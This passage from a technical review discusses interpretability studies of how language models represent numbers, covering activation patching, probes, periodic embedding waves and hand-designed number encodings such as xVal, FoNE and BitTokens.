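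Juan and colleagues describe the hidden part as an abstract number held in reserve, but another of their tests is also consistent with a simpler description. When they took the readout part from 52 and the hidden part from 67, the model wrote 57 in 51.6% of cases, combining the tens digit of 52 with the units digit of 67. This could happen if later layers extract the 7 from a representation of the whole value 67, or if the model stores the 6 and the 7 separately.

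### More than the same next digit

One objection is that two tasks look alike near the output only because the same digit comes next. The hidden directions also help to test this objection, because they don't contribute directly to the choice of that digit.

The researchers compared the hidden parts across text, images, addition and subtraction by fitting a scaled rotation between each pair of conditions, using 80 of the numbers from 0 to 99. They then used the rotation to match the other 20 numbers, and the closest match was correct in 75.5% of cases, compared with 5% for guessing. Accuracy was 38.3% for thirteen random directions that the output layer also can't detect, and 5.2% when the numbers were shuffled before fitting.

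The objection cannot explain the whole similarity, because the numbers have the same arrangement in directions that do not determine the current digit. The swap between 52 and 57 also supports this conclusion. If the model's activity at this point reflected only the 5 it was about to write, exchanging the hidden parts could not have changed the answer.

A weaker version of the objection is that the hidden parts match because the model is preparing the same second digit. With 20 candidates, about two numbers share each units digit, so if the hidden parts contained only this digit, they would identify the right number about half the time. The actual rate of 75.5% suggests that they contain more.

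These matches depend on a fitted rotation, so they show only shared geometry. The earlier tests of direct reuse involved the whole causal subspace, and the swaps of hidden parts used donors from one condition at a time, so it is unclear whether later layers read the hidden part along the same directions in every condition.

The hidden directions are also not specific to arithmetic. In a control, Gemma copied a number, as in "Repeat this number: 43 =". Juan and colleagues projected its activity onto the hidden directions learned from arithmetic and compared it with the activity for calculated results. With one example per number, a map fitted between copying and arithmetic found the right number in 65.1% of cases, compared with 57.9% for a map between different arithmetic conditions. The distances between numbers agreed less well between copying and arithmetic (correlation 0.52) than within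 arithmetic (0.63). The hidden part thus seems to represent a number that the model is about to write, however it obtained that number. A common decoding step would need such a representation, although the researchers did not test whether changing the hidden part changes what the model copies.

### A second model and longer answers

Ministral-3-14B, which also writes one digit at a time, showed the same pattern more weakly. Its causal subspace has 32 dimensions, 23 of them hidden.

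| Measure | Gemma4-12B-it | Ministral-3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the shared first digit after the swap | 0.965 | 0.971 |
| Next digit follows the hidden part | 77.6% | 38.9% |
| Complete answer is correct when both parts come from one number | 79.9% | 28.6% |
| Complete answer follows the hidden part after the swap | 69.2% | 31.3% |

In Ministral, the swap redirected the answer about as often as an edit that took both parts from the same number did. The low rates therefore probably mean that the 32 directions only partly control the answer, rather than that the model divides the work differently.

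Both experiments use answers of at most two digits, so they can't show how far ahead a model prepares its answer. *The Lookahead Limitation* proposes that models look only one digit ahead when they add. That covers all of a two-digit answer, but it would not be enough for 147 + 255 = 402. The hundreds add up to 3 and the tens to 9, so the first digit is 3 or 4 depending on whether the units produce a carry. A model that used only the hundreds and tens could not determine which. Swapping hidden parts in three-digit answers could show whether Gemma already has the last digit at the start of the answer.

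Llama 3, by contrast, writes a number such as 578 as one token, so it must get all three digits right at once. *Modular Arithmetic* reports that separate groups of neurons in Llama 3's middle and later layers control the separate digits. The researchers ran the model on 347 + 231 = 578 and replaced the activity of the group for the units digit with its activity from 261 + 512 = 773. If that group controls only the units digit, the answer should become 573. Across 200 additions in Llama 3 8B, replacing one group's activity produced the predicted number in 51% of cases for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds.

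This complicates the idea that the model first represents the result as one value and then decodes it. If Llama 3 produces the digits in parallel, it may never need to separate 578 into digits. The main experiments used only problems without carries, in which each digit of the answer is independent of the others. The researchers conclude from a supplementary experiment that additions with carries use the same mechanisms. The groups were large, however, and together covered about 60% of the neurons in a typical layer. The units group may also overlap with the neurons that compute sums on circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10, since those periods determine the last digit. The two accounts would then partly describe the same neurons.

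For each digit, the researchers also compared the 100 most important neurons in addition with those in subtraction. Between 9% and 20% were the same, far more than the roughly 1% expected by chance, but most were specific to one operation. These neurons help compute the digits as well as write them, so the low overlap does not show that the operations have separate decoding steps.

### Results that probes can read

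Štefánik and colleagues used prompts of the form "The result of 17 × 35 is" to look for the result inside a model before it answers. For each of the four basic operations, they trained probes on every layer to predict the correct result. Their wave-based probes recovered more than 80% of products, so models seem to encode results in a pattern similar to the one they use for numbers in the input.

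For Llama 3.2 3B, the researchers also checked whether a probe in at least one layer could find the correct result, both when the model answered correctly and when it didn't.

| Measure | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model's answers | 100% | 99.8% | 90.4% | 5.9% |
| Probes find the result when the answer is right | 98.6% | 99.97% | 73.9% | 94.1% |
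| Probes find the result when the answer is wrong | no errors | 56.8% | 26.3% | 94.4% |

In multiplication, the probes found the correct result much less often when the model was wrong, so many of its errors probably arise before the result is complete. In division, the probes did equally well whether the model was right or wrong, so the model may compute the quotient and then fail to write it. However, the researchers trained the probes on correct answers, so the probes may have learned to do part of the division from information about the operands. Counting a success in any layer also gives the probes many chances to find the correct result.

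A probe for the correct result does not reveal which answer the model will give, so *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) used separate probes for the correct result of a three-digit addition and for the first digit the model would write. A circular probe was enough to recover that digit.

Štefánik and colleagues also tried to correct wrong answers by changing the model's activity. For each number y from 0 to 999, they constructed a vector e_y that their probe decodes as y. They then mixed this vector into the activity h:

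h′ = αh + (1 − α)e_y

If α is 0.7, for example, the new vector is 70% original activity and 30% constructed vector. Steering towards the correct result fixed up to 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors across three models. These are best cases, because the researchers report results for each layer, operation and type of probe using the α that worked best. An α chosen in advance would probably have fixed fewer errors.

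Steering shows that later layers can sometimes turn a vector with the wave pattern into the right tokens on problems where the model would otherwise fail. It did not improve the model's calculations, because the researchers supplied the right answer. Each operation had its own probes and vectors, so the experiment does not test whether operations share a decoding step. The researchers could have tested this by using vectors from addition to correct multiplication errors.

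A cruder intervention removed one layer at a time, targeting layers where the probes could often read a correct result before the layer but not after it. Accuracy rose in four of six tests. Removing layer 4, for instance, raised multiplication accuracy from 90.4% to 92.9%. But the probes found very few correct results in the early layers, so the gain may not come from protecting results the model had already computed.

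### Right sums behind wrong months

Questions about months provide clearer evidence that a model can compute a result and still fail to express it. Llama-3.1-8B answers them by adding ordinary numbers and then converting the sum back into a month. Feucht and colleagues found that the model's accuracy depends heavily on the size of the sum. Months repeat in a cycle of 12, weekdays in a cycle of 7 and hours in a cycle of 24.

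| Size of the sum | Months | Weekdays | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to one cycle | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| One to two cycles | 68% | 88% | 81% |
| Two to three cycles | 31% | 25% | 18% |

When the model gives the wrong month, the error could be in the addition or in the conversion to a month. For "twenty months after October", it has to add 20 + 10 = 30 and then convert 30 to June. For month questions the model had answered wrongly, the researchers copied its internal result into plain addition problems. The patched model wrote the correct sum, such as 30, in 63% of cases. The rate across all month questions was similar, counting answers exactly 100 too high as successes, so the sum seems to be about as easy to recover when the model gives the wrong month. These patches often fail even when the model's original answer is right, so the other 37% of cases do not show that the addition went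 wrong.

When Feucht and colleagues patched in the opposite direction, copying sums from plain addition into questions about months, Llama made more mistakes as the sums grew. These mistakes closely matched those it makes on ordinary questions about months. Llama solves 97% of the plain additions correctly, so these mistakes, too, must arise mainly in the conversion that follows the sum. Similarly, models often answer incorrectly when asked which of two numbers in different notations is larger, even though they distinguish the larger one internally.

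The model therefore computes a sum and decodes it in at least partly distinct steps. The same internal sum becomes 14 in an addition problem and February in a question about months, so the prompt determines how the model expresses it. Patching a sum from a question about months into an addition problem never made a month more likely.

However, decoding is not fully shared, because plain addition doesn't require converting 14 to February. The model was also worse at explicit questions such as "What is (6 + 8) mod 12?" than at comparable questions about months, which suggests that it does not convert sums with a general procedure for remainders. Feucht and colleagues did not analyse how the conversion works, and the model may go from 14 to February without representing 2. If it does reduce 14 to 2 first, one could defend the guess by counting that reduction as part of the computation, so that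 decoding only has to turn 2 into February.

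## Where the encoding comes from in training

Maltoni and Ferrara's guess that a large model learns its number encoding once is also a claim about training. Every task shares the same embedding table, and the structure of the embeddings could come from arithmetic problems or from ordinary text in which numbers are prices, years and page numbers. Researchers have trained models on altered data to find out. Others have designed encodings by hand, which helps show whether a single encoding could serve every operation.

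### Waves without readable digits

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared the number embeddings of many systems. Waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 stood out in transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, in newer recurrent networks such as Mamba, and in word embeddings such as GloVe. They also stood out in a list of how often each number occurs in a collection of text. These waves probably arise because people write round numbers more often than others.

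The researchers then checked whether a linear classifier could read a number's remainder from its embedding. They trained several kinds of network, most with about 300 million parameters, on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. Their score, Cohen's κ, corrects for guessing among T possible remainders:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

A κ of 0 means chance accuracy, and 100% means perfect accuracy. For the last digit (T = 10), a κ of 85% means the classifier was correct about 87% of the time.

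The transformer reached 96% for odd versus even and 85% for the last digit. Gated DeltaNet, a linear recurrent network, reached 95% and 78%. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, stayed at chance for every remainder, although its waves with period 10 were stronger than the transformer's.

### Why strong waves are not enough

Fu and colleagues explain this result with a theorem. Sort the numbers from 0 to N − 1 into T groups by remainder, where T divides N. Let μ_r be the average embedding of group r and μ the overall average. The combined power of all waves that repeat every T numbers is

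Φ_T = (N/T) Σ_r ‖μ_r − μ‖²

According to the theorem, a linear classifier can't beat chance if Φ_T is zero, but a large Φ_T doesn't guarantee that it will. This is because Φ_T depends only on the distances between the group averages, not on how widely the numbers in each group are scattered.

The proof uses embeddings with a single entry. Here is a small case of it for odd and even numbers:

e(n) = 5 × (n mod 2) + B × ⌊n/2⌋

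The last term is B times n/2, rounded down. The table shows the embeddings for two values of B.

| n | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B = 0.1 | 0 | 5 | 0.1 | 5.1 | 0.2 | 5.2 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 0.4 | 5.4 |
| B = 6 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 11 | 12 | 17 | 18 | 23 | 24 | 29 |

In both rows, the odd numbers are on average 5 higher than the even ones, so Φ₂ is 62.5 in both. With B = 0.1, a cut at 2.5 separates odd from even perfectly. With B = 6, odd and even numbers alternate along the line. A linear classifier can cut the line only once, so it gets at most six of the ten right.

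If N consecutive integers lie in order along a line, a linear classifier predicting their remainders when divided by T can split the line into at most T stretches, with one predicted remainder for each. In every full cycle of remainders within a stretch, the classifier gets only one number right. Its accuracy is therefore at most 1/T + (T − 1)/N, which is 10.9% for the last digit of the numbers from 0 to 999. The LSTM has a similar problem in 1,024 dimensions, because the embeddings of numbers with the same last digit vary so much that the groups for different digits overlap.

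The first half of the theorem is slightly too strong. Suppose four even numbers have the embeddings −3, 1, 1 and 1, and four odd numbers all have 0. Both averages are 0, so Φ₂ is zero, but a threshold at 0.5 classifies seven of the eight correctly. The claim holds for logistic regression, the classifier that Fu and colleagues used, if it is fitted to all the numbers. The best fit then gives the embedding zero weight.

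The peaks in GPT-2 XL's embeddings, described earlier, therefore could not have shown by themselves that the last digits of numbers are readable, but the κ scores show that they are. In eight pretrained models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, including GPT-2 XL, κ was at least 98% for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. For division by 7, it was close to chance in every model except DeepSeek-V3, the largest, which reached 84%.

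### What a model learns from ordinary text

Fu and colleagues trained the same transformer several times, removing different information each time, to find out which features of text make the last digit readable.

| Change to the training | κ for the last digit |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4% |
| The model sees at most eight numbers together | 77.2% |
| The model sees 64 tokens at a time | 72.0% |
| The model sees at most two numbers together | 53.0% |
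| The model sees only one number at a time | 45.0% |
| The model sees two tokens at a time | 40.6% |
| Sequences of numbers come from other documents | 28.8% |
| Random numbers replace the originals, with the same overall frequencies | about 0% |

The waves were nearly identical in all of these models. But how well the last digit can be read from the encoding depends on both the words around a number and the other numbers nearby. Even a model that never saw two numbers together learned something about last digits from the words alone. The experiment doesn't show which phrases matter most.

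Several kinds of evidence in the training text contribute to the encoding, and both the waves and the classifier's accuracy grew smoothly during training. "Learned once" therefore does not mean learned from one kind of evidence or at one moment.

The network's design and the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts its weights, also matter. The transformer's κ for the last digit was 85.4% with an optimizer called Muon and 72.1% with the more common AdamW. Gated DeltaNet also did better with Muon, but Mamba-2 did slightly better with AdamW. The LSTM failed with both 4 and 12 layers, so size alone doesn't explain the failure. Adding a residual stream like a transformer's raised the LSTM's κ to 39% for the last digit and 85% for odd versus even.

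An encoding learned from text can also help with arithmetic. Zhou and colleagues found that models trained on addition from scratch were less accurate than pretrained ones and used only the long waves. Giving an otherwise untrained model the pretrained number embeddings solved the problem. This is good evidence for reuse across stages of training, because the embeddings came from general text and the rest of the network had learned nothing from it. The experiment covered only addition, so it doesn't show whether the same embeddings would help as much with other operations.

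Fu and colleagues also fine-tuned two of their models to add six-digit and nine-digit numbers. The model first trained on normal text learned faster than the one first trained on random numbers. That comparison is harder to interpret because the second model's later layers had also never been trained on numbers used sensibly.

### What a model learns from addition

The encoding can also come from training on addition alone. Fu and colleagues trained transformers this way, using a tokenizer that splits long numbers into groups of three digits. The classifier read remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly when the operands had up to nine digits, with either optimizer, but stayed near chance when every operand and answer was below 1,000 and therefore a single token. One of these single-token models suddenly began to solve new problems late in training, while another with the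 same optimizer never did.

The difference comes from carries between tokens. In 314158 + 271942 = 586100, the tokens are

| | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| First operand | 314 | 158 |
| Second operand | 271 | 942 |
| Answer | 586 | 100 |

The second tokens add up to 1,100, but the model has to write 100, the remainder after division by 1,000. Every token of a long answer is a sum of this kind, so waves whose periods divide 1,000 are useful. When the numbers are single tokens, the sum never wraps around, so the examples would be equally correct for addition modulo 1,000 or modulo 1,111 and don't favour any particular period. This may be why Zhou and colleagues' models learned no short waves from addition alone, since their numbers were single tokens too.

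These networks use one table for both input embeddings and output scores, so learning to output the correct remainders also changes the vectors that encode the operands.

Two further experiments support the explanation, the first more clearly than the second. On additions of six-digit numbers, a model with three-digit tokens learned the pattern, while a model that mostly had one token per number did not. In tests of other number bases, remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15 became readable in base 15, as expected, but no remainders became readable in base 16. Fu and colleagues suggest that a model benefits only if the base splits into factors with no common divisor, as 10 does into 2 and 5. But carries alone should make periods of 2, 4 and 8 useful in base 16, and three bases are too few to establish the rule.

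### Agreement between different models

If training text and tokenizers shape the encoding, models with similar text and tokenizers should learn similar encodings. Štefánik and colleagues used representational similarity analysis to compare the input embeddings of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. For every pair of models, the distances between numbers were more similar than the distances between 1,000 random tokens, although some Phi models matched the others less well.

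They also ranked the waves in each model by strength, and the 63 strongest had the same frequencies in all eight models. A list of 1,000 values can contain 500 different frequencies, so two random selections of 63 would share only about eight by chance. But the results from Fu and colleagues show that systems with the same main peaks can still differ in whether their digits are readable, so the agreement in distances is more informative than the agreement in frequencies.

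Neither finding shows that a model reuses its encoding between tasks, because the comparison covers only input embeddings, which all tasks share by design. Comparing later layers between models would not show this either, since two models could match perfectly in each task while both used different directions for different tasks, or have very different encodings while each used its own for every task. The exception, OLMo 2 32B, showed that a model can add well without the usual embeddings.

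### Encoding a number as a length: xVal

Hand-designed encodings allow a different test because the designer fixes the encoding, so any difference in how well a network learns two operations can't come from differences in how it encodes their operands.

Golkar, Pettee and colleagues (2023), in *xVal*, proposed one of the simplest schemes. Every number becomes a single token, whose embedding is a learned vector v multiplied by the number's value:

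e(x) = x · v

A separate output layer produces each number as a single value instead of choosing digits. The scheme puts all numbers on a line, so similar numbers have similar embeddings.

Golkar and colleagues designed xVal for scientific data, where this smoothness is an advantage. They compared it with four encodings that write numbers as text. In temperature forecasts, xVal's mean squared error was 0.0043, while the best text encoding's was 0.0045 and the other three had errors above 0.05. When networks had to infer the size of a planet's orbit, xVal's error on values missing from the training data was about 25 times smaller than that of the best text encoding. But two of the text encodings had much smaller errors than xVal for the planet's mass.

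Exact arithmetic is harder for xVal because transformers repeatedly rescale their vectors to a standard length, which removes much of the information that xVal stores in the length. To limit this loss, xVal keeps its inputs between −5 and 5. If a designer fits the numbers from 0 to 999,999 into the positive half of this range, neighbouring numbers are only 0.000005 apart, so an error too small to matter in a temperature forecast is enough to make a sum wrong.

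### Encoding a number as angles: FoNE

The group that found waves in GPT-2 XL went on to build an encoding from them. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *FoNE*, also give each number a single token, but they use one circle for each decimal place:

φ(x, T) = [cos(2πx/T), sin(2πx/T)]

The periods T are powers of ten. For a number with one digit before the decimal point and two after it, they are 10, 1 and 0.1. The number 4.17 then has these angles:

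| Period | Remainder of 4.17 | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.17 | 150.1° |
| 1 | 0.17 | 61.2° |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 252° |

On the first circle, 4.17 and 4.18 are 0.36° apart, so the less significant digits need their own circles. The model produces two values for each output digit, and the decoder picks the nearest of ten points on a circle.

The researchers trained small transformers from scratch on each operation. The table shows their accuracy on new problems.

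| Encoding | Decimal addition | Subtraction | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoNE | 100% | 100% | 98.56% |
| One token per digit | 99.85% | 99.71% | 81.21% |
| Llama 3 tokens | 97.94% | 91.66% | 8.05% |
| xVal | 0.44% | 3.41% | 0% |

FoNE also needed less data, reaching 99% accuracy on six-digit decimal addition with 6,400 examples, while the two ordinary tokenizers needed 64 times as many.

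Adding circles with periods based on 2 and 5 to those based on 10 made almost no difference. Circles based only on 5 gave 1.52% accuracy on decimal addition, because they put digits such as 2 and 7 at the same point. Periods of 2 and 5 may therefore make the encoding in pretrained models more robust, as Zhou and colleagues suggest, without adding information that period 10 lacks.

The numbers were short and each network learned only one operation, so no network had to share an encoding across operations. These results are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that one encoding can serve every operation.

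### Why multiplication is harder on circles

In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026) propose nine requirements for a good number encoding. They judge that xVal fails several, including range and precision, and that FoNE fails only the last, which is that a network should be able to learn all the core operations.

A network can add numbers encoded on circles just by adding their angles, as in the Clock algorithm, but multiplication has no such rule. The table compares the two operations on the circle with period 100.

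| | Calculation | Angle, minus full turns | Last two digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 + 35 | 61.2° + 126° | 187.2° | 52 |
| 17 × 35 | 35 × 61.2° | 342° | 95 |

The second row is correct, since 17 × 35 = 595, but to compute it the network has to convert the angle of 35 back into the number 35. Multiplication also magnifies errors. If the network's value for the angle of 17 is off by 1°, the sum is off by 1°, less than a third of the distance between neighbouring numbers, while the product is off by 35°, almost ten numbers.

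Kreitner and colleagues argue that to multiply two numbers, a network must recover the digits of both, multiply them, carry, and convert the result back into angles. For 17 × 35, the digit products give 7 × 5 = 35 units, 1 × 5 + 7 × 3 = 26 tens and 1 × 3 = 3 hundreds, which add up to 35 + 260 + 300 = 595.

They also offer a proof that no shortcut exists, but it doesn't justify so strong a conclusion. One part assumes that every circle of the product depends on many circles of each operand. This is false for whole numbers, because the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the operands. Another part covers only methods that multiply entries of one encoding by entries of the other, but a network with several layers can do more. FoNE's 98.56% on short multiplications also shows that the difficulty can be overcome in some cases. The argument works better as an explanation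 of why multiplication takes more work.

Encoding logarithms as angles would instead make multiplication simple and addition hard. No useful encoding can make both operations simple rotations. If adding 1 always turns a circle by one fixed angle and doubling always turns it by another, the two angles must be equal, because both operations take 1 to 2. But then the same turn takes 100 to both 101 and 200, so these two numbers share a point on the circle.

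Kreitner and colleagues tried giving a network both kinds of angle and having it select one, but could not get this to work.

### Encoding a number as bits: BitTokens

Their own scheme, BitTokens, uses the 64 bits with which computers commonly store decimal numbers. The value of a number is

x = (−1)^s × (1 + f) × 2^(E − 1023)

Here s is one bit for the sign, E is a whole number stored in 11 bits, and f is a fraction stored in 52 bits. For example, 52 = 1.625 × 2⁵, so its bits are as follows:

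| Part | Value | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Sign s | 0 | 0 |
| Exponent E | 1028 | 10000000100 |
| Fraction f | 0.625 | 101, then 49 zeros |

Each bit of a number has its own entry in the embedding, set to −1 if the bit is 0 and 1 if the bit is 1. Another 64 entries encode the number's reciprocal, such as 1/52 for 52. The output layer predicts each bit of the answer separately.

A network can read each bit of this layout directly, but the layout does not turn any operation into a rotation, and addition needs carries again. To multiply two numbers, the network can add the exponents, multiply the fractions (each with its leading 1) and compare the signs. To divide, it can multiply by the reciprocal.

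Kreitner and colleagues trained a transformer with 117 million parameters on comparisons, arithmetic and ordinary text together. The numbers had up to 15 significant digits and ranged in size from 10⁻¹⁴ to 10¹⁵. An answer counted as correct only if it was exact.

| Task | xVal | FoNE | One token per digit | BitTokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest or largest in a list | 0.1% | 85.9% | 99.1% | 99.9% |
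| Sorting | 0% | 57.4% | 95.5% | 99.8% |
| Addition and subtraction | 0.2% | 76.7% | 96.2% | 97.7% |
| Multiplication | 3.0% | 16.4% | 78.4% | 97.8% |
| Division | 1.3% | 13.6% | 51.4% | 98.2% |

FoNE did far worse at multiplication here than in its designers' tests. The much longer numbers here are a likely cause. That would fit the explanation above, since errors in the angles grow with the size of the number that multiplies them. Competition between tasks is not the main reason, because a network trained only on multiplication with FoNE still got just a third of the significant digits right before its first error.

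With BitTokens, one small network learned all five tasks well from a single encoding. This is the clearest evidence that sharing an encoding across operations is possible. The designers imposed the encoding, however, so the result does not show that language models learn to share one on their own.

Part of BitTokens' success came from presenting easier problems first in training. Without this ordering, their multiplication score, measured by the share of significant digits right before the first error, fell from 99% to 39%, while one token per digit scored 48%. BitTokens were also weaker at calculating the mean of a list, even when a network trained only on that task. It got 53% of the digits right, compared with 97% for one token per digit. A model that writes one digit at a time runs through all its layers for every digit, while a model using BitTokens has to produce the whole answer in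 one pass.

The encoding serves division so well because one part of it, the reciprocal, is there mainly for division. Without the reciprocal, the division score fell from 99.5% to 35.1%. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) describes an encoder that also combines features suited to different purposes. It adds together three parts: waves with power-of-ten periods, the logarithm of the number's size, and the number's sign. A single encoding can thus serve many operations even if they don't all use the same part of it. GPT-J's encoding may work similarly, since multiplication and division seemed to use something outside the helix.
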